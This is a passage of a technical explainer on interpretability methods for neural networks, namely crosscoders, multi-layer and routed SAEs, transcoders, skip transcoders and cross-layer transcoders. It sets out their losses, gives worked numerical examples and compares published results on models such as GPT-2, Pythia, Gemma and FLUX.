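Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but all layers share one vector of feature strengths. A feature therefore has a single strength on each token and a separate direction at every layer. The table shows a feature that represents years in a crosscoder covering layers 5 to 7 of a model with two-dimensional activations.

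| Layer | Encoder reading | Direction written | Contribution to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (2.0, 0) |
| 6 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| 7 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 2.0) |

The readings add up to 2.2, and a bias of −0.2 brings the strength to 2.0. The feature still counts as one feature even though its direction turns by 90 degrees between layers 5 and 7.

Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoders to minimise

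$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^{\,l} \rVert_2,$$

where $d_i^{\,l}$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes at layer $l$. The penalty multiplies each strength by the summed lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, so those vectors no longer need a fixed length.

In the example, the year feature has a penalty of 2.0 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6, times $\lambda$. Three single-layer features with the same strength and directions would have the same total penalty, 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, times $\lambda$. The shared feature, however, takes up one place in the dictionary instead of three, which leaves two for other features. The equal penalty also makes the loss comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs with the same $\lambda$.

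The penalty can instead use the length of a single vector made by joining a feature's decoder vectors from all layers. The shared feature would then have a penalty of 2.0 × √3 ≈ 3.5, against 6 for the three separate ones. This version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features in the whole model, but it makes it less clear which layers a feature belongs to, because it barely penalizes adding a small decoder vector at another layer. If a feature already has a decoder vector of length 1 at layer 5, adding one of length 0.1 at layer 6 raises the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.1, but raises the length of the joined vector only from 1 to 1.005.

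The summed penalty has the opposite fault, because it can remove a feature from layers where the feature is present but weak. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature's true contribution at layer 7 has length 0.15, leaving it out adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the squared error, while writing it in full adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the penalty, so training drops it. Training also drops any other contribution shorter than $\lambda/2 = 0.2$.

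Researchers noticed this effect in crosscoders that compare two models and have one decoder per model instead of one per layer. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model. Training with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize decoder length, largely solved the problem. In a crosscoder that spans layers, a penalty on decoder length could make features look more local than they are.

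### Acausal and causal variants

The crosscoder described so far is acausal. The strength of the year feature depends partly on layer 7, so we cannot compute it when the model has only reached layer 5. This is acceptable for cataloguing features but awkward for tracing causes, because a later layer helps determine a feature that supposedly acts at an earlier one. Causal variants restrict which layers each feature can read from and write to.

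| Design | A feature reads | A feature writes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One layer | The same layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal crosscoder | One layer | Only outputs computed after the point it reads |

Cross-layer transcoders are strictly causal crosscoders that predict MLP outputs.

A causal crosscoder can shorten a circuit. Suppose one feature reads at layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and a second feature reads at layer 10 and depends strongly on the vector the first writes there. The circuit graph can link the two features directly and skip the eight layers between them. Lindsey and colleagues warned that such a graph probably differs from the model's own causal structure. For example, something in the network may actively maintain the first feature at layer 6, and the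 direct link would hide it.

### Results on an 18-layer model

For their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled the activations so that each layer mattered about equally. For each compute budget, they tried different dictionary sizes and training lengths and kept the best combination.

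With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. But each crosscoder feature takes more compute to train than an SAE feature, because it has an encoder and a decoder at every layer. A crosscoder with 100,000 features uses about as much training compute as 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each (1.8 million features in total). At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

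The crosscoder did far better on a count of active features over the whole model, using many fewer than the SAEs did together for the same reconstruction error. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, since a crosscoder feature counts once even if it writes 18 different vectors. The result still shows that much of the activity at different layers is redundant, because sharing features between layers would not have helped if they had little in common.

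They also tested designs that require less compute. In one, each feature covered a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed almost linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size offered an especially good trade-off. Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones, but they needed three to four times as many features for the same performance. With a faster implementation of the decoder, they might take less compute to train than separate SAEs.

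For most features in the acausal crosscoder, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and shorter at the layers before and after it. Some features faded abruptly, while many remained substantial at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but drifted considerably even between layers where the feature stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues did not test interpretability systematically, but their impression was that the features were about as interpretable as SAE features.

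### Later tests on open models

The most detailed later test gave less favourable results. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoders used BatchTopK, with an average of 64 active features per token.

They measured how widely each feature spreads in two ways. First, they divided the summed lengths of its decoder vectors by the length of the longest one, which gives 8 if all eight are equally long and 1 if only one has a nonzero length. Second, they hid one layer at a time from the encoder, recorded the relative change in the feature's strength, and divided the sum of these changes by the largest. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4, with 3 coming from layer 5 and 1 from layer 6. Hiding these layers changes the strength by 75% and 25%, so the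 second score is 1.00 / 0.75 = 1.33, even if the feature's eight decoder vectors are equally long.

On Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 for the decoder measure and about 2 for the encoder measure. Demou and colleagues concluded that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn cross-layer features. That may be too strong, because an encoder needs to read information only once even if eight layers carry it, and weakly causal crosscoders read from a single layer by design. The low encoder average does show that the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors are poor evidence of which layers determine the feature's strength.

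The crosscoders also reconstructed activations less accurately than per-layer SAEs on all four models. On Gemma 2 2B, they left 22% of the variance unexplained, against 13% for the SAEs. Demou and colleagues trained the SAEs with the same settings as the crosscoder, which would give each SAE 64 active features for a single layer, while the crosscoder had 64 for all eight. The Anthropic comparison instead held the total number of features constant, so the two results don't contradict each other.

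They then tested how well features could pick out known categories, such as the topic of a news article or the programming language of a piece of code. The table shows the average F1 score over six tasks, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
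| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder is a proposed improvement that builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, so the layers no longer learn their weights independently. During training, the masked version also hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability but still has to reconstruct it, which discourages features that rely on one layer.

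Features depended on more layers only when shared factors and masking were combined, which roughly doubled the encoder measure. But masking lowered the F1 score by 5 to 9 points, so the higher scores came from the shared factors. These results give little reason to think that features that depend on more layers detect concepts better. In favour of masking, a language model classified between 1,195 and 3,319 features of the masked fmxcoder as representing a concept, compared with 128 to 405 for the standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues caution that these classifications are not always reliable, and they trained each version only once per model.

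### One set of weights for every layer

Sharing one encoder and decoder across all layers takes fewer parameters than giving each layer its own. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) proposed a single dictionary for the outputs of every layer, before SAEs became common in language-model research. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on all layers, treating the activation at each layer as a separate training example. Each feature therefore has the same direction throughout the network, but its strength can vary by layer.

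This design fails when a feature changes direction between layers. Suppose a multi-layer SAE learns the direction (1, 0) for the year feature from the earlier example, whose activations are (2.0, 0), (1.6, 1.2) and (0, 2.0). Its readings are 2.0, 1.6 and 0. At layer 6 it misses the (0, 1.2) part, which is 36% of the squared length, and at layer 7 it misses the feature completely. The SAE needs at least one more feature to cover the later layers, so its dictionary again contains duplicates of the same feature.

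Lawson and colleagues found that a typical feature was active at several layers over a large sample of text, but usually at only one layer for any given token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active. They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by the feature's strength. If a feature is active at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 4 on the other half, the variance is 1 over the whole sample and 0 for each token. In their SAEs, the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens. They then applied a learned linear map to each layer, intended to make its directions more like those of the last layer. The overall pattern stayed similar, so a simple change of coordinates does not seem to account for most of the drift.

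They had started with a crosscoder-like design, which joined the activations from all layers into one vector, but dropped it because it couldn't show how a feature's strength changes through the network. Crosscoders have this limitation because each feature has one strength per token, so its profile over the layers is fixed and only its overall size varies. If the model detects a year at layer 3 in one sentence and at layer 8 in another, a single crosscoder feature cannot represent the difference.

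One compromise is to share weights only between similar layers. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) grouped neighbouring layers of three Pythia models by the angle between their activations and trained one SAE per group. With the same training compute, the group SAEs left 10.8%, 13.8% and 18.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.5%, 14.6% and 18.8% for smaller SAEs at every layer. Reconstruction got worse as the groups included layers whose activations differed more in direction, as the year example would suggest.

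*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which also uses one shared SAE but applies it to only one layer per token. A small router adds up the activations from all the layers it covers, gives each layer a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. With three layers and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The router picks the most probable layer, here the first, multiplies its activation by 0.67, and passes the result to the SAE.

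Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. With 64 active features, it found 22.5% more interpretable features than their baseline SAEs, and replacing activations with its reconstructions changed the model's predictions less than using those of a TopK SAE at a fixed, fairly deep layer. The comparison of predictions is hard to interpret because RouteSAE often replaced shallower layers, which are easier to reconstruct. Choosing layers at random also gave higher interpretability scores than using the single-layer SAEs, so some of the benefit comes from training on several layers.

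Shi and colleagues' crosscoder yielded only about 200 interpretable features, against more than 4,000 for RouteSAE. But they had to build the crosscoder from Anthropic's description, and said that their implementation and activation threshold might not represent the method fairly. RouteSAE is also poorly suited to following a feature through the network, because it describes only one layer per token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise RouteSAE for finding cross-layer features.

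### From shared features to computation

A crosscoder can show that a feature spans layers 5 to 9, but not which computation produced it. Suppose the feature's decoder vectors grow steadily over those layers. Several MLPs may each have added part of the feature, as in cross-layer superposition, or one MLP may have created it at layer 5 and later layers amplified it. Both processes can produce the same activations, so training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations cannot reveal which one occurred.

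Crosscoders also don't describe how features combine inside an MLP. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examined this in a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, using an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 features that covered 17 points in the network. For each token and MLP neuron, the feature that contributed most to the neuron's input accounted for, on average, only 30% of the total size of the contributions. Keeping only the largest contribution to each neuron in the second layer preserved just 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered. Most of what the MLP does therefore depends on several features together. Adding a training penalty on the smaller contributions raised the figure to 63% but made the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

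Lindsey and colleagues studied the computation more directly with a crosscoder for a single MLP. The crosscoder computes its features from only the residual stream before the MLP, but uses them to reconstruct both that activation and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups, which write to only the activation before the MLP, only the MLP's output, or both. Features that write only to the output may represent something the MLP has newly computed. We can find their inputs with the same dot products that link the features of separate SAEs. One output feature responded to words for uniqueness, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words, such as "special", in particular contexts.

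The features that write both before and after the MLP often had quite different directions in the two places. An MLP may therefore pass on many features while changing their direction, which would help explain the drift between layers.

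## Transcoders: sparse features in place of each MLP

A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through a wide layer of sparse features, so it can replace the MLP in the network. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder for a single MLP, it reconstructs only the MLP's output.

### Why features on either side of an MLP are hard to connect

Suppose one SAE describes the residual stream before an MLP and another describes the MLP's output. A feature from the first SAE usually feeds many neurons. Each neuron applies its nonlinearity to the sum of its inputs, so one feature's effect depends on which other features are active.

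The problem appears even with a single neuron that adds the strengths of two features, "inside brackets" and "year", subtracts 1.5, applies a ReLU and writes the result in the direction of a third feature, "closing bracket due". On a token where "inside brackets" has strength 1 and "year" has strength 0, the ReLU's input is −0.5, so the output is 0 and a small change in "inside brackets" has no effect. On a token where both have strength 1, the input is 0.5, and each extra unit of "inside brackets" adds a unit to the output. The link between "inside brackets" and "closing bracket due" is therefore 0 on the first token and 1 on the second. This dependence enters the gradient formula for linked SAEs through the matrix $J_{\text{layer}}$, which changes from token to token.

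Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explained that an experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames would too. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but doesn't show how important the feature is on any particular prompt.

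Other researchers had already suggested predicting an MLP's output with sparse features, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study the idea in detail. Their transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but $x$ is now the MLP's input, and the decoder's output $\hat{y}$ has to match the MLP's output. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

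Each transcoder feature reads from one direction in the MLP's input and writes to one direction in its output. The only nonlinearity in between is the feature's own ReLU, so no other feature at that layer affects the feature's output.

### The link between two transcoder features

Let feature $i$ belong to the transcoder at an early layer $l$ and feature $j$ to the transcoder at a later layer $m$. Before its ReLU, feature $j$ has the reading $e_j \cdot x_m + b_j$, where $e_j$ is the direction it reads and $x_m$ is the residual stream just before the MLP at layer $m$. Every earlier component has added its output to that stream, so

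$$x_m = \text{embedding} + \text{attention outputs} + \sum_{l<m} \text{MLP}_l.$$

Replacing each earlier MLP by its transcoder turns the last term into a sum over features, in which feature $i$ adds its strength $f_i$ times the direction it writes, $d_i$. The dot product with $e_j$ distributes over the sum, so the contribution of feature $i$ to the reading of feature $j$ is

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

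The part in brackets depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. Only the strength $f_i$ changes with the input.

In the following example, the feature "closing bracket due" reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has a bias of −1.0. Three features at an earlier layer write to the same token. The two tokens are "1984" and the "19" from a year that the tokeniser has split in two.

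| Earlier feature | Direction written | Link | Strength on "1984" | Contribution | Strength on "19" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside brackets | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Year | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Unfinished number | (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |

On "1984", the contributions total 2.2, and adding the bias of −1 leaves the feature active with strength 1.2. On "19", they total 0.6, which the bias lowers to −0.4, so the feature stays off. We can see from the links, without running the model on a prompt, that an unfinished number suppresses the feature.

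The formula covers only the direct route. If feature $i$ also activates a feature at a layer in between, that route appears as two further links. Most models rescale the residual stream before each MLP by a factor that varies from token to token, so the links are fixed only up to that factor. The derivation also assumes that the transcoders approximate the MLPs well, since any error adds a contribution that belongs to no feature.

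Attention brings in features from other tokens. For each earlier token $s$, an attention head multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, scales the result by an attention weight $A_{ts}$ and adds it to the current token $t$. The contribution of feature $i$ on token $s$ to feature $j$ on token $t$ through this head is therefore

$$A_{ts}\; f_i(s)\; (e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i).$$

If "open bracket" has strength 2 on an earlier token, the fixed part is 0.9 and the head's attention weight is 0.5, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9. The attention weight depends on both tokens in a complicated way, so Dunefsky and colleagues treated its value from the model's run as a constant. Their links therefore show what a head moves between tokens but not why it attends to one token over another, and they miss any feature whose role is to redirect attention.

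### First tests on small models

Because the links between features are fixed, Dunefsky and colleagues could try to work out what a feature means without looking at any text. They picked random features in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and followed links back to features in the first layer. They could then take the dot product of each first-layer feature's reading direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one first-layer feature, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko", which are endings of Eastern European surnames.

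One of the randomly chosen features had strong links from features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons inside citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The texts on which it was most active confirmed the guess. The researchers did only a handful of these case studies, and they acknowledge that a systematic analysis would have been stronger evidence.

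In a second study, they examined how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A few transcoder features in the eleventh layer recovered most of the model's performance, while the same result required many more neurons. But performance fell sharply when they included the 24th feature on their list, which raised the score of every year about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance.

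They also compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. At equal sparsity, replacing the MLP with a transcoder raised the prediction loss no more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction, and sometimes less. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because the learning rate was tuned on transcoders. In a blinded rating of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features had a clear meaning, a difference too small to favour either method.

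### The skip transcoder

A larger comparison the following year did find a difference in interpretability. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained TopK versions of both methods on 8 billion tokens each. They also proposed a variant, the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

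The extra term is there because, while the same $K$ features stay active, a transcoder without it is a linear map whose output can vary in at most $K$ directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the MLP's output has 2,304 dimensions, so 32 active features cover only a small part of the ways it can respond to a change in its input. $W_{\text{skip}}$ models a linear part of the response in all dimensions, and the features model the rest. $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ start at zero, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ starts at the average MLP output, so an untrained skip transcoder always predicts that average.

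To score interpretability, Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples. A language model then used the description to decide which of 100 new examples activated the feature. Half of the examples activated it, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives these detection scores and the percentage increase in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaced the MLP's output. All results are with 32 active features.

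| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2 | 80.9 | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7 | 83.8 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 79.4 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 | 79.6 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best on both measures in every model. The plain transcoder, trained only on Pythia-160M, scored well on detection (78.7%) but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. The gap was wider with 64 active features, where the transcoder raised the loss by 1.46% and the SAE by 0.79%. The SAE has an easier task because it takes the MLP's output as its input and only has to reproduce it.

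The two studies may disagree about interpretability because they used different SAEs. In their blinded rating, Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs that read the MLP's input, as a transcoder does, and found hardly any difference. Paulo and colleagues used SAEs that read the MLP's output, so part of the advantage they found could come from where a feature reads rather than from what it learns to predict.

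The skip connection makes causes harder to trace, because an earlier feature can also affect a later one through $W_{\text{skip}}$. This link, $e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i$, is still the same for every input, but $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to future work. They also found that transcoders are about as prone as SAEs to feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "lion" stops a general one such as "starts with L" from activating where it should.

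### Neurons in disguise

The case for transcoders assumes that an MLP's neurons are poor units of analysis and that training finds better ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this assumption in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

Matching features to neurons takes some care, because recent models use gated MLPs. A gated neuron takes two readings of its input, a gate $g$ and a value $u$, and outputs $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and the output is roughly

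$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

A large positive output therefore needs an input along the sum of the neuron's two reading directions, and a large negative output needs one along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding direction of the same unit.

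They examined 13 public transcoders, including six from Gemma Scope 2 with about 262,000 features each. The table describes them at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Gemma 3 model | L0 | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 45 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 1B | 148 | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| 4B | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 4B | 154 | 12.7% | 66.6% |
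| 12B | 47 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for most activations, because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. They are almost absent in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

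The copies are not exact. In Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active on about a third as many tokens as its neuron. The texts that strongly activate a neuron are about as consistent in meaning as those that activate a transcoder feature, but the texts across the neuron's whole activation range are less consistent. A neuron feature that is inactive when its neuron is weakly active can therefore be easier to interpret than the neuron. This would help explain why transcoder features score well on interpretability even when they correspond to neurons that researchers had dismissed as polysemantic.

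#### Sparsified MLPs

If the neurons are reasonable units, a sparse version of the original MLP should compete with a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned output at first had a larger error than always guessing the average output. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct it.

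With this correction, the pruned MLPs changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, measured by KL divergence, despite explaining less of the variance in the original MLP's output. Adding a skip connection increased the explained variance but didn't improve the predictions further. The pattern held across the models tested. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction's training loss included KL divergence, which a transcoder trained only to match MLP outputs doesn't directly optimise.

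#### Comparing derivatives

An MLP and a transcoder can give similar outputs and still respond differently to a change in their input. The matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, describes that response. For a transcoder with ReLU features, the Jacobian is the sum of the matrices $d_i e_i^{\top}$ over the active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared it with the MLP's Jacobian by flattening both Jacobians into vectors and taking the cosine between them.

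At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features alone. The whole transcoder's cosine is low partly because of sparsity. If an MLP's Jacobian were the 2 × 2 identity matrix, a single active feature that reads and writes (1, 0) would have a cosine of 0.71, even though it matches the Jacobian exactly in that direction. But pruned neurons are sparse too, and without any correction they matched or exceeded the full transcoder in the late layers. Sparsity also doesn't explain why the alignment comes almost entirely from the neuron features.

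Retraining gave a similar result. Of the 256,000 features in one transcoder for this layer, about 20,400 had a close counterpart in a second transcoder trained from a different random seed. Of those, 12,600 were neuron features. About 89% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 3% of the other features.

#### Are transcoder features new units?

These results weaken the claim that transcoders find units beyond the MLP's own neurons. In late layers, the transcoder features that recur between runs and respond to changes as the MLP does are mostly neurons with their weak activations removed. The fixed links between these features are also less novel than they seem, because the neurons' own weights give nearly the same dot products.

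Neurons do not account for everything, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. In another case, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" through three neurons that also responded to unrelated things, and the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red. It is uncertain whether the model uses these more specific features. The Jacobian test covers only very small changes, and the study did not generally test non-neuron features by intervening on them.

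Training also affects the result. In the TopK transcoders trained for the study, neuron features made up 13% to 25% of activations at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with the stricter cutoff of 0.7. They made up about 64% in the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, with the cutoff of 0.6. Non-neuron features in the TopK transcoders often stayed close to their random starting directions, which could explain why they differed between seeds. Most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder moved much further. Better training might therefore produce more features that are both new and stable.

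### Replacing many MLPs at once

Replacing one MLP tests a transcoder under favourable conditions, because it receives the same kind of inputs as in training. When transcoders replace the MLPs at many layers, each one after the first receives a residual stream that contains the errors of those before it. Small errors can add up across layers or make the inputs to later transcoders unlike those they were trained on.

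*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured this in FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images from text. The model starts from noise and refines it in four steps, running the whole network each time. In its first 19 layers, image and text tokens have separate MLPs. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for each of the two MLPs in the first 16 layers. The MLPs' inputs change between steps, so each transcoder also takes the current step as input.

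Individually, the image transcoders left between 4% and 30% of the variance unexplained, with 82 to 605 active features per token. The text transcoders left at most about 1%. Mazur and colleagues then replaced the MLPs with all 32 transcoders at once and generated images for 512 prompts. Just before the final decoding into pixels, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original model's. The images kept their composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The test left most of the network intact, because the last three layers with separate MLPs and the 38 layers after them ran as before.

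The errors also limit how much the features can explain. To trace an image feature back to its causes, Mazur and colleagues kept each transcoder's error as a separate node, as Marks and colleagues had done with SAEs. In the pruned graphs, earlier features accounted for an average of 46% of an image feature's reading. Error nodes, which also covered untraced features, accounted for 30%. For text features, earlier features accounted for 84%.

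Even so, the links helped identify useful interventions. The model tends to draw a "white stop sign" in red. Suppressing one feature for red raised the share of images in the requested colour from 36% to 56% over eight such prompts. Suppressing three more features chosen from its causal graph raised the share to 82%. Choosing the three by how often they were active together with the red feature gave 77%, which was not significantly different. According to a human annotator, suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 14% of images, against 22% for those chosen by co-activation. When a vision-language model judged the same images, the difference was smaller and no longer significant.

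Training all the transcoders together can keep errors from building up. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) placed sparse transcoders at all 28 layers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model. Their transcoders had an easier task than replacing the MLPs outright, because at each layer the MLP from before the fine-tuning still runs and the transcoder adds an estimate of what the fine-tuning changed.

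The training loss penalised differences between the original model and the one with replaced layers, both in the final predictions and in the residual stream at every layer. A further term, the bridging loss, penalised any change in the predictions when one model's activations at a given layer were fed into the remaining layers of the other. This trained each layer to work with both original and replaced neighbours. Without it, the residual streams still matched well, but mixing original and replaced layers changed the predictions much more.

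With the old MLPs and no transcoders, the model's top choice of next token differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. With transcoders, it differed on 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features per layer (about three in the whole network) and on 9.2% with 10 per layer. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly on the same data gave 8.5%. Replacing only some of the layers always changed the predictions less than replacing all of them, so the later transcoders were not simply correcting earlier ones' mistakes. The model could still write coherent answers thousands of tokens long, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. But the old MLPs still do most of the computation in this design, and the features explain only what fine-tuning added to them.

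## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Like separate SAEs, per-layer transcoders have to learn a new copy of a feature at every layer that writes it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids these copies because each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs at Anthropic and used them to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its next token on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

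### Equations and loss

For one token, let $x^l$ be the residual stream just before the MLP at layer $l$, and let $y^l$ be that MLP's output. A CLT computes

$$f^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f^{k}.$$

Each layer has one encoder, a decoder for its own MLP output, and a separate decoder for each later layer's MLP output. The features of layers 1, 2 and 3 together predict the third MLP's output, for example. A three-layer model needs three encoders and six decoders. A 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B needs 351 decoders, which is the main reason CLTs take more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

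Training covers all layers at once and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \lVert y^l - \hat{y}^l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert d_i^{\,l}\rVert_2\, f_i^{\,l}\big),$$

where $d_i^{\,l}$ is a single long vector made by joining all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $l$. The constant $c$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off. If $c$ times the length of $d_i^{\,l}$ is 1, the penalty is 0.76 for a feature with strength 1 and 0.995 for one with strength 3. An L1 penalty would triple between the two. The tanh penalty is closer to a count of active features, so it does less to shrink the strong ones.

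### Why the traced paths get shorter

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their own research model. These models rescale the stream before each MLP, so information written early becomes a smaller part of what the MLPs read as later layers add larger vectors. Later MLPs have to write the information again to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each rewrite, but a CLT can store all the rewrites as the decoder vectors of one feature.

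They compared the two methods on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT reduced these to features at layer 1. On this prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path has fewer places where a missing feature can break the trace.

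But the simpler graph can leave out real interactions. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT misrepresents its computation.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

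Attribution graphs start from a replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions substitute for every MLP output. Attention runs as usual. Errors build up across layers, as with per-layer transcoders, so the replacement model may predict a different token from the original model.

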